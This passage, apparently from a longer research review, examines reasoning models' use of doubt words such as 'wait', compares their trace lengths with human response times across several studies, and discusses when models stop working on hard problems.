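Two papers from March 2026 reach the opposite conclusion about the value of these words. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, argue that a model can make better use of its uncertainty by putting it into words, because the words become input for later steps. They use nine "epistemic tokens" as rough signs of such statements: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check".

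Some corrections follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction, while others begin with doubt alone. In four reasoning models, doubt alone started 22% to 35% of the corrections that led from a wrong path to a right answer. Ordinary models rarely corrected themselves, and hardly ever without a visible problem. Their later steps often followed logically from a mistake, so there was no contradiction to notice.

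Most of the reasoning models' doubts were false alarms. On average, only 24.4% of the corrections that began with doubt alone followed an actual error in the reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues argue that the doubts are still worthwhile, because missing an error and getting the answer wrong is worse than using some tokens on an unnecessary check.

One experiment tested whether expressing doubt can help a model recover from a failed attempt. It used wrong solutions from two Qwen3 base models, each cut off at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length. The model then continued each one four times, either directly or after a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" With the remark, the models recovered from about 15% of the failures. Without it, the recovery rate fell almost to zero for solutions cut at 90%. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked nearly as well, so the exact wording mattered little.

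The test used only attempts already known to be wrong, which favours doubt because reconsidering could not spoil a correct solution. In ordinary use, the same remark would also interrupt correct solutions and might spoil some of them. The researchers also did not compare the remark with a neutral word, which would have shown whether any interruption helps.

Kou's group did use a neutral word, inserting either "Wait" or "Next" after a correct step in OLMo 3's solutions. A language model judged that the final version of OLMo revised the step 20.8% of the time after "Wait" and 5.5% after "Next". But the judge recognised only about 27% of the revisions that human experts identified in a sample, and an automatic check for changed values was also unreliable, so Kou and colleagues consider the test inconclusive. Kim, Luo and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5, to classify corrections,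 so their counts of doubts and false alarms may be inaccurate. Their recovery rates depend only on whether the final answer was right, so they don't have this problem.

Kim's group also offer a mathematical argument. They assume that, while a model's uncertainty about the answer is above some level $\eta$, each epistemic token reduces it by at least $\delta$. If the model writes such a token with a probability of at least $\rho$ at each step, the average number of steps $T$ before uncertainty falls to $\eta$ is limited by

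$$T \le \frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

where $H_0$ is the uncertainty at the start, measured as entropy. With a starting uncertainty of 2, a target of 0.5, a probability of 0.05 and a reduction of 0.1, the model needs at most 300 steps on average. This shows that occasional doubts are enough if each one helps. But whether each one helps is exactly what is in dispute, and the loops that Ding and colleagues describe suggest that many don't.

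### Training models not to express doubt

A model can still express doubt when certain words are blocked. When Kim, Luo and colleagues blocked their nine tokens in two larger reasoning models, the models sometimes used other expressions of uncertainty, and accuracy fell by around 10%.

The researchers therefore also trained the habit away. They told each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, kept 800 of its correct solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 50.0% to 30.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all five models in the experiment got worse.

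*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in self-distillation, a common training method in which a model learns to imitate the output it produced with extra help, such as the correct solution. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used an average of 182.5 epistemic tokens per answer without help and 8.8 with the full solution in the prompt.

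The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other.

| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on answers written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuned on answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

The loss may have little to do with the words themselves, because the answers written with help were also about six times shorter (roughly 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000). A model that already has the solution can leave out the search for it, so a student model trained only on such answers would get no examples of how to find a solution.

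In another experiment, the researchers penalised ten epistemic tokens (the earlier nine and "likely") during reinforcement learning, even when the answer was right. Performance was again lower, but by less than with self-distillation. This experiment comes closer to isolating the words, so it is better evidence that they, or the reasoning that goes with them, contribute to accuracy.

### Why the findings differ

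The next table compares several of these experiments. All the models in it learned from DeepSeek-R1 traces.

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Change | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Made eight expressions less probable | MATH-500 | About the same |
| Hwang and colleagues | 32 billion | Blocked words associated with wrong answers | Average of three tests | 81.0% → 77.3% |
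| Hwang and colleagues | 32 billion (s1.1) | Blocked words associated with wrong answers | Average of three tests | 70.2% → 71.2% |
| Kim, Luo and colleagues | 32 billion | Fine-tuned on answers without doubt | AIME 2024 | 80.0% → 43.3% |

The results disagree partly because the studies suppress the words in different ways. Blocking words while a model writes leaves its abilities intact, and it can use "but" or "let me verify" instead. Fine-tuning changes what the model tends to do, so it may remove the checking along with the words. The lists of words also differ. Hwang's group blocked "wait" and "alternatively" along with ordinary words such as "in" and "if", so the drop from 81.0% to 77.3% may partly come from awkward sentences.

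The effect of blocking "wait" also depends on the model. It can help small models that get stuck in loops more than models that usually follow the word with a useful step. This may be why blocking the words hurt the model trained on 800,000 examples but not s1.1, which was trained on about 1,000. Kou's reinforcement-learning runs show that a model can do well without ever learning to write "wait", but a model that has learned to reconsider after the word may depend on it as a cue.

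Expressing doubt seems to help a model most when it can't rely on a familiar method. In earlier work on chemistry questions, self-distillation had made answers both shorter and more accurate, but Kim, Luo and colleagues point out that those questions came in only six main types, which appeared in both training and testing. In their own experiment, they varied the number of mathematics problems used for training. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on them with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning, and it also did worse on new problems. Doubt was not the only thing that varied, so its usefulness on unfamiliar problems is a plausible explanation for these results but not an established one.

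These explanations are compatible with the evidence that much of the checking comes after the answer is fixed. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect from the model's internal activity when the answer was fixed, and stopped the reasoning there. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its usual accuracy with 39% fewer tokens. When they required five detections in a row before stopping, it kept 98% with 26% fewer. This method doesn't block any "wait" that comes earlier, when the answer can still change.

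### How "wait" compares with a human "um"

Clark and Fox Tree argue that "um" announces a delay the speaker expects, and that listeners have to infer any doubt from the situation. A model has no such delay to announce. It usually writes "wait" after completing a step, before rechecking it. The closest human counterpart is therefore probably a speaker's "no, wait" or "I mean" before a correction.

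In one respect, a model's "wait" is more informative than human disfluency. Yılmaz and colleagues detected no relation between people's disfluency and the accuracy of their answers, while OLMo 3 wrote "wait" two to three times as often after an inserted error as after a correct step. But the two studies measured different things. People were disfluent before answering from memory, while the model was reacting to an error already in the text. A fairer comparison would have people think aloud while working through the same partial solutions.

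Human fillers and a model's "wait" are both hard to interpret without knowing which person or model produced them, because the rate of use varies widely among people and among models. A single model's rate can also change severalfold with further training or a different temperature. A reader would need to test the particular model at the settings in use before treating its "wait" as evidence of an error.

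The largest difference between a human "um" and a model's "wait" may be who uses it. An "um" mainly helps a listener, though it may also affect how sure the speaker feels, while a model's "wait" always becomes input for the model itself. So a few words of doubt can lead the model to fix a failed solution, and one "wait" can lead to a long series of them.

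## Whether models think longer on problems that take people longer

Trace length is the closest thing a reasoning model has to a person's thinking time, and every extra "wait" adds to it. If models write more on problems that take people longer, a long trace could suggest that people would find the question hard. Since late 2025, researchers have tested whether trace length matches human thinking time on tasks ranging from simple sums to judgments about hate speech, and have argued about what a match would mean.

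### Seven kinds of problem

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with the number of tokens in reasoning traces, mainly those of DeepSeek-R1. They used seven tasks. One was the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid became another and applies the same change to a new grid. The next table describes the other six, with figures from a follow-up study, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*

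| Task | Problems | People | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 (both formats) | 96.0% |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | 60 (both formats) | 95.1% |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6% |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 | 83.9% |
| Relational reasoning (if A is taller than B, and B than C, who is tallest?) | 84 | 310 | 72.1% |
| Everyday judgments about causes | 144 | 58 | 81.6% |

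The researchers timed the people but counted tokens for the model. As MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on how much work it does on a problem. The token count doesn't depend on the hardware, and it is a fair estimate of total computation because each token takes roughly the same amount. Human response times are a rough measure too, since they include reading the problem and pressing a key.

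Arithmetic was the least demanding task and the ARC challenge the most demanding for both people and models. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give an average correlation of 0.57 between trace length and response time within a task, and a correlation of 0.97 across the seven task averages. De Varda's group found similar patterns in five other open models.

### What these correlations can show

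Follow-up studies usually correlate the logarithms of the two measures:

$$r = \mathrm{Corr}(\log C,\ \log RT)$$

Here $C$ is the number of tokens the model writes on each problem and $RT$ is people's average response time. Suppose four problems take people 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and a model writes 100, 200, 150 and 400 tokens on them. The correlation is 0.86, and it is the same for a second model that writes twice as much on every problem. The measure depends on how a model divides its tokens among the problems, so a model that writes far too much on all of them can still score well.

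A correlation of 0.57 means that differences in trace length account for about a third of the variation in response times within a typical task. The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven averages, from tasks as different as adding two numbers and decoding a grid. Almost anything that grows with the size of a task would probably correlate with both trace length and response time.

The length of the question is one such factor. Longer questions take people longer to read, and may also lead a model to write more. Researchers can allow for this with a partial correlation:

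$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If trace length has a correlation of 0.50 with response time, and question length has a correlation of 0.50 with trace length and 0.67 with response time, then the correlation between trace length and response time falls to 0.26 after controlling for question length. Question length therefore accounts for about half of the apparent match.

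All these figures compare one problem with another. They can't show whether successful attempts at the same problem take longer than failed ones.

### Three objections and the replies

In 2026, PNAS, which had published the study, printed three critical letters and a reply to each. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if long traces reflect the work a problem requires, changing their length should change accuracy. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on six of the tasks at several effort settings, including one with no trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as one-digit numbers, although the two-digit sums took people longer. Reasoning models can also write long traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2.

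The accuracy test is less decisive than it looks. Someone who takes three seconds over 17 + 26 and one second over 2 + 3 won't become more accurate if given twice as long for each, because both sums are easy. The condition with no trace is harder to dismiss. It suggests that the model could do most of these tasks without the text whose length matched human thinking time. But He and colleagues found that models depended heavily on their traces for harder problems, such as those in MATH-500.

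Vankov and colleagues offer another explanation for the match. Models train on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, so they may have learned to write more when a problem looks hard, even if they don't need the extra steps. Vankov and colleagues also dispute the original paper's broader conclusion that human-like reasoning doesn't require a system built to manipulate symbols. Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models have developed symbolic processes of their own, so a match with people would not settle whether human-like reasoning requires such a system.

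According to Hu and Wang, de Varda's group defended the match in its reply by pointing to several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic, such as carrying a digit. Hu and Wang cite the same reply in attributing the long trace for 2 + 2 to a floor effect. Presumably a reasoning model writes some minimum amount on any problem, and its traces grow with difficulty only above that minimum.

Marin Dujmović's letter compared people and reasoning models to a bird and a car. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, but they work differently, so studying an engine would reveal little about wings. De Varda's group replied that they were claiming a similarity in how effort varies with the problem, not a shared mechanism. Two very different systems could show that similarity if both had adapted to the same demands. This defence is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the suggestion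 in MIT News that reasoning models' approach to thinking is human-like in at least one important way.

In the third letter, Yueqing Hu questioned whether a trace records the model's computation. The trace's tokens might be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce what comes next without describing how it reaches the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study that gives this concern some support. In the study, 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

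De Varda's group replied that the length of a trace can be informative even if the trace isn't faithful. People's descriptions of their own thinking are also unreliable, but researchers still learn from how long people take to think. This argument applies only to length, so it doesn't justify reading a "hmm" in the trace as a report of doubt.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on how much effort a model is told to use. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same six tasks at low, medium and high effort. More effort might strengthen the match or make no difference, or the match might be strongest at medium effort if models think too little at low effort and too much at high effort.

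They found no clear change. The average correlation within a task was about 0.51 at every setting, and the correlation across task averages stayed at about 0.89. To weigh the evidence, they calculated a Bayes factor for each pair of settings:

$$\mathrm{BF}_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the match changes})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the match stays the same})}$$

The three Bayes factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference as if it did. Researchers conventionally call evidence moderate when this ratio is at least 3. These results are inconclusive, partly because each test used only 12 pairs of correlations.

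A bigger problem is that the effort setting hardly changed the traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of tokens at low effort as at high effort. The differences were larger for logic and relational reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang acknowledge that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting had failed to change trace length, which was the case for much of their data. They interpret the setting as an upper limit on length, and training as what has already determined how the model divides its tokens among problems.

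That may be true only of these models or of fairly easy problems. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that, in a decision-making task, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. The same weakness may affect the test by Vankov's group, who used gpt-oss-120b on the same tasks. If low, medium and high effort produced similar traces, we would expect similar accuracy, and only the condition with no trace would be informative.

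Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more useful. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, problems without carrying against problems with it, two numbers against three, and one-digit numbers against two-digit numbers. Across two formats, two models and three settings, the models wrote more on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons. Because the settings barely affected the traces, this is closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times than to 48 independent ones.

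The size of the differences also partly followed the human pattern. Adding a third number clearly slowed people down and lengthened the models' traces. Carrying slowed people significantly in sums written in digits but not in words, and gpt-oss-120b wrote significantly more when sums in digits required carrying. The smaller model matched this pattern less closely. A fixed template that makes every trace long would not produce these differences.

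The one exception among the 48 was a comparison of one-digit with two-digit numbers. Vankov's group had found similar token counts for the same contrast, using only 12 sums. The number of digits seems to affect these models less than it affects people.

### Models that copy another model's traces

If models match people because they have copied long solutions to hard problems, a model trained directly on such solutions should show the match clearly. Hu, Peng and colleagues tested this with six distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning smaller models on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They compared these with R1, with instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes, and with DeepSeek-V3, a large model that normally answers without writing a reasoning trace. They told the ordinary models to think step by step.

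| Models | Average correlation with human response times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 |
| Six distilled models | 0.34 |

The distilled models were more accurate than their instruction-tuned counterparts (90.0% against 85.7% on average), but their traces matched human response times less well. The study's title refers to a Chinese idiom about someone who imitates how people walk in the city of Handan and forgets their own way of walking.

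This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation by Vankov's group, because imitating long solutions weakened the match. Hu, Peng and colleagues go further and conclude that the match comes from reinforcement learning, but they did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without it. DeepSeek-V3 and the instruction-tuned models also had correlations not far below R1's. Much of the match may come simply from a capable model writing out its steps, since problems with more steps take both people and models longer.

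Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker match to a "Linear Inflation Law", in which distilled models write about 2.44 times as much whatever the problem, but multiplying every trace's length by the same number would leave the correlation unchanged. The 2.44 figure comes from comparing averages (tokens divided by accuracy), which can hide large differences between problems. The distilled models must have lengthened their traces by a larger factor on some problems than on others, in a pattern unrelated to what people find hard. One possible cause is the repetitive checking that Ding and colleagues found in a small distilled model.

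The comparison also isn't entirely like for like, because the researchers counted only the tokens in the trace for distilled models but the whole reply for ordinary models.

### Choosing the likeliest explanation

A syllogism or a sum often looks hard before anyone tries to solve it, so a model could learn to write more when it sees "not" or a third number. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, looked for a task without such clues. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The possible explanations were that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, and nothing in the form of the question shows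 how hard the choice is.

In the study, 120 people each answered 40 items from a set of 160. Question length correlated with response time at 0.67, so Arthur used partial correlations. Among seven reasoning models, these ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest value of all, 0.20, but its difference from DeepSeek-R1 (0.33) was not statistically significant.

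Some of the remaining variation is noise, because different groups of people take somewhat different times over the same items. Arthur estimated that gpt-oss-120b's traces accounted for 35% of the variation that any measure could have explained. The models' trace lengths are noisy too. When Arthur ran gpt-oss-20b 25 times at its recommended temperature and averaged the trace lengths, its partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.23 to 0.32. A single trace is therefore a less reliable guide to difficulty than the average of several, just as one person's response time is less reliable than a group's average.

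People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing. Items with poor or misleading clues seem to be hard for both people and models. The questions came from a public collection, so the models may have seen some of them in training. However, Arthur points out that models that had memorised the answers should have made few errors.

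Arthur also found that more reasoning effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the items. This supports the suspicion that Vankov's group saw little change in accuracy because most of their problems were too easy.

### Judgments with no right answer

Developers mostly train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) tested whether models still think longer on the problems that take people longer when the task has no correct answer. In the study, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

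Davidson set the difficulty of choosing between two posts in advance. The choice is easy if one post contains a racist slur and the other a mild insult. If both contain the same slur, one has to consider other details, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer when the slurs were the same, and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer. Because the experiment varied difficulty directly, it gives better evidence of a common cause than a correlation across existing problems does.

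The correlation between response time and trace length was low for single decisions, but rose steeply when Davidson averaged over decisions of the same kind.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Correlation, range of six models | Highest possible, given noise in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | – | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| Same slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
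| Same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Same slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

When Davidson put decisions into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, so averaging alone did not cause the increase. The traces reflect what makes a kind of decision hard, but they barely predict how long one person will take over one pair. Those times also depend on reading speed, attention and how carefully the person answers surveys.

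The experiment also suggests that people and models take longer when the slurs are the same because the most obvious clue can't settle the choice, which leaves more to compare. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces mentioned the posts' topic in 95% of cases when the slurs were the same and 78% when they differed. They also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were the same. In one case, the model chose a post with 26 likes and an approving reply over a post with 2 likes. This could be the explanation of the correlation that Dujmović called for, though the summaries may not accurately describe how the model decided.

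A model could still have learned in training to write more about any close comparison, as Davidson acknowledges. That possibility matters more for theories of reasoning than for practical use. For the 20% of pairs with the longest traces, the models chose the same post as the person 51% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the 20% with the shortest traces, they agreed 75% to 95% of the time. A moderation service could therefore use trace length to decide which cases to send to a human reviewer.

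### Where the match disappears

The match between how long models think and how long people take was almost absent in *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), a study of made-up words. Italian speakers judged similarity of meaning in two experiments, each with 60 participants and 50 items. In the first, participants chose which of two made-up words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning to a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the second, the target was made up and the options were real words. The researchers gave the same items to two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, using two prompts.

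Only one of the eight correlations between trace length and response time was statistically significant (0.28, for o4-mini). If there were no relation, eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. In the second experiment, o4-mini also wrote more on items that divided people's opinions (correlations of 0.34 and 0.29 with the two prompts), but DeepSeek-R1 did not. Chen, Loca and their co-authors conclude that the results don't support a general correspondence between trace length and human difficulty on such tasks.

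The study could easily have missed a weak relation. With 50 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the 0.23 that Arthur found for Qwen3-32B would probably have gone undetected. But in the first experiment, both reasoning models also differed from people in their choices, agreeing with individual participants no more often than expected by chance.

A likely reason is that people and models rely on different clues. Italian speakers respond to fragments that resemble parts of real words, while a model receives the word split into tokens, which may cut across those fragments. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". A pair of words that is difficult for a person may therefore be easy for a model, and vice versa.

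The match is therefore best established for tasks where the problem gives people and models the same material to work through, such as numbers to add, statements to combine or details of two posts to compare. Its strength varies even among these tasks. For de Varda's own tasks, Davidson gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89, but Arthur cites 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning, which is below Davidson's range. None of these studies used questions like the year Albania declared independence, where a person has to search memory and may say "um". Fedorenko and de Varda say they still want to find out how models handle problems that depend on world knowledge.

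## When people and models stop working on a hard problem

People and models may differ in when they stop, even if they spend longest on the same problems. A person stuck on a puzzle can give up after a minute, while a model may write thousands more tokens before giving a wrong answer. Correlations between trace length and human response time can't reveal this difference.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) therefore distinguishes difficulty registration from deliberation allocation. Difficulty registration is how much the time spent varies with the difficulty of the problem. Deliberation allocation is how further work is distributed once a problem proves hard. In the made-up example below, half the attempts at each problem succeed.

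| Problem | Agent A, successes | Agent A, failures | Agent B, successes | Agent B, failures | Average for either agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 min | 8 min | 8 min | 12 min | 10 min |
| Medium | 24 min | 16 min | 16 min | 24 min | 20 min |
| Hard | 48 min | 32 min | 32 min | 48 min | 40 min |

The two agents' average times match perfectly, but A's failures are a third shorter than its successes, while B's are half as long again.

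### Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

Wang looked for this difference in the data that de Varda's group had released, together with the original human data for three of the tasks. The models were six open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Wang left out arithmetic because the models made no errors on it.

Harder problems take longer and also produce more failures, so a simple comparison of right and wrong attempts would mix difficulty with persistence. Wang's regression therefore gives each problem its own baseline, called a fixed effect:

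$$\log t_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \beta_{\text{model}}\, c_i M_i + \delta_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{problem}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the length of attempt $i$, in seconds for people and tokens for models, $c_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong, and $M_i$ is 1 for models and 0 for people. $\delta$ and $\gamma$ adjust for each agent's typical attempt length and for the problem, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much longer people's successful attempts are than their failed ones on the same problem. The interaction, $\beta_{\text{model}}$, measures how far models differ from people in this respect.

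The next table gives the interaction along with percentages calculated from separate regressions for people and models.

| Task | Human attempts | People's successes, compared with failures | Models' successes, compared with failures | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (H-ARC) | 4,091 | 27% longer | 24% shorter | −0.66 |
| Everyday judgments (INTUIT) | 1,536 | 11% longer | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
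| Relational reasoning (Cortes) | 20,052 | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

On the visual puzzles, people took longer when they succeeded than when they failed, while models produced longer traces when they failed. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (an interaction of −0.66 log units). The everyday judgments gave a similar result, although the human difference was not statistically significant on its own.

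The relational task is harder to interpret. Both people and models spent longer on successful attempts when Wang analysed them separately, but the joint regression gave the largest interaction of the three tasks. That regression uses one baseline per problem, shared by people and models, and people's times largely determine it because there are nearly 40 human attempts for each model trace. If a problem is harder for models than for people, the models' long failures on it can look like persistence. The difference between the separately estimated coefficients is only −0.11 on this task, compared with −0.51 on the visual puzzles and −0.43 on the everyday judgments. Each model also made only five to eight errors here, so the task provides little evidence of a difference.

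People's failed attempts at the visual puzzles varied widely. The fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people seem to have given up early, while others worked hard. Allowing for the number of changes halved the time gap between successful and failed attempts, so part of that gap may be the time it takes to fill in a complete answer.

On the visual puzzles, the models' failed traces also contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than successful traces of similar length. Wang's list of hedges includes "wait", "hmm" and "actually", so many of the hedges were revision markers. On the relational task, the difference in hedges was not significant, but failed traces repeated more of their own phrases.

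The data include only one attempt per model and problem, so the regression compares, for example, DeepSeek-R1's success on a puzzle with another model's failure. The other model may have written more because it found that puzzle harder. The human data have a similar weakness because they don't identify the participants. Careful people may have been both slower and more often right.

Repeated attempts at the same problem give some support to the result for models. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, cite a study of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition that had received both right and wrong answers. On 72% of them, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. Wang's sample did not include the leading commercial models, so whether the pattern holds for them is unknown.

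### When more work is worth its cost

Wang interprets the results with a resource-rational account, in which an agent keeps working as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The net value of one more step is

$$\mathrm{mVOC}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\right] - \kappa$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the expected value of stopping now with the best available answer, and $\kappa$ is the cost of the step. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and a minute of work costs 0.05. If another minute would raise the chance of being right from 0.30 to 0.45, it is worth taking. If it would raise the chance from 0.95 to 0.96, the person should answer now, and if from 0.05 to 0.06, they should give up. Doubt alone therefore doesn't determine whether to continue. The formula looks only one step ahead, so it can also recommend quitting a problem that needs several fruitless minutes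 before a breakthrough.

People don't seem to use a single fixed standard for deciding when to stop. *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014) proposes that they accept lower confidence the longer they have worked. In its experiments, answers that took longer came with lower confidence, even when participants could reply "don't know". In *Its Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) adds a separate threshold for giving up, so that a person answers when confident enough, opts out when confidence is too low, and also has a limit on how long to spend. Across three experiments with 596 people, the opt-out rate varied with the task and the incentives, but people's confidence when opting out stayed about the same and did not depend on the time spent.

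A long attempt that fails may still have been reasonable, since the work may have looked promising until the end. A model may make long failed attempts because it overestimates what more reasoning will achieve, or because its training penalized extra tokens little or not at all.

### What training gives a model for stopping

The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. The penalty $\kappa$ for continuing is therefore zero until the model reaches its token limit, so any chance of improving the answer is a reason to continue.

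The training method can make failures longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examines GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens does. It also reinforces short right answers more strongly than long ones. This could produce the short successes and long failures that Wang found. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right.

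This can't be the whole explanation, because in Wang's data DeepSeek-V3 gave longer replies when it got relational-reasoning problems wrong, even without a reasoning trace. Problems that are hard for a model may lead to both longer replies and more errors under many kinds of training.

Developers can penalize length, but a common way of doing so gives a model little reason to abandon a failing attempt. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a reward of $1 - \gamma L$ for a right answer of $L$ tokens and 0 for any wrong answer. If $\gamma$ is 0.00002, another 1,000 tokens reduce the expected reward by about 0.02 for an attempt that is almost certain to succeed, but by only 0.001 for one with a 5% chance of success. According to the paper, simply adding such a penalty also often lowers performance.

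*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses a reward that subtracts points for length on questions where short reasoning is more accurate and adds points for length where long reasoning is more accurate. This should help a model divide its tokens among questions, but when the reward favors long reasoning, even a wrong answer scores higher if it is longer.

Rewarding models for admitting defeat addresses failures more directly. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. Without special instructions, five models almost never gave up, however hard the puzzle. When the researchers encouraged one of them to admit defeat, its overconfident attempts were still two to three times as long as its refusals.

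They then trained two Qwen models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The next table shows the share of unsolved puzzles on which each model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing.

| Training | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 78.6% |
| New reward only | 99% | 23% |
| New reward and examples of refusal | 7% | 1% |

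The reward alone failed in the smaller model, probably because the model refused too rarely during training to learn that refusing brought a higher reward. The researchers therefore turned its failed attempts into examples of refusal, which lowered the figure to 7% with no loss of accuracy on these puzzles.

Those examples kept the failed reasoning and replaced only its ending, so they gave the model more direct training in admitting failure than in stopping early. On the hardest puzzles, its responses averaged 6,156 tokens, compared with 7,042 for the model trained with the reward alone. The reduction was larger on graduate-level science questions, where responses became 25% shorter and accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.3%.

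Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that models use their effort rationally even when the reward includes no penalty for effort. The models had to find which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. As the number of variables grew, the models shifted from testing pairs one by one to eliminating many at once, unless the type of problem made elimination inefficient. This is good evidence that models adapt their method to the problem. The study provides little evidence about giving up, because the reasoning models solved nearly all the problems.

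### When the answer settles

Cutting reasoning traces short also shows how much a model gains from continuing. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five open models at every tenth of their length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. One model lost accuracy in the final tenth because of how it formatted its answers.

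The extra reasoning also made some correct answers wrong. On between 7% and 11% of the science questions, the answer was right with no reasoning trace but wrong with the full trace. Internal confidence rose along the trace for both right and wrong answers, as it did in the models that answer questions about images.

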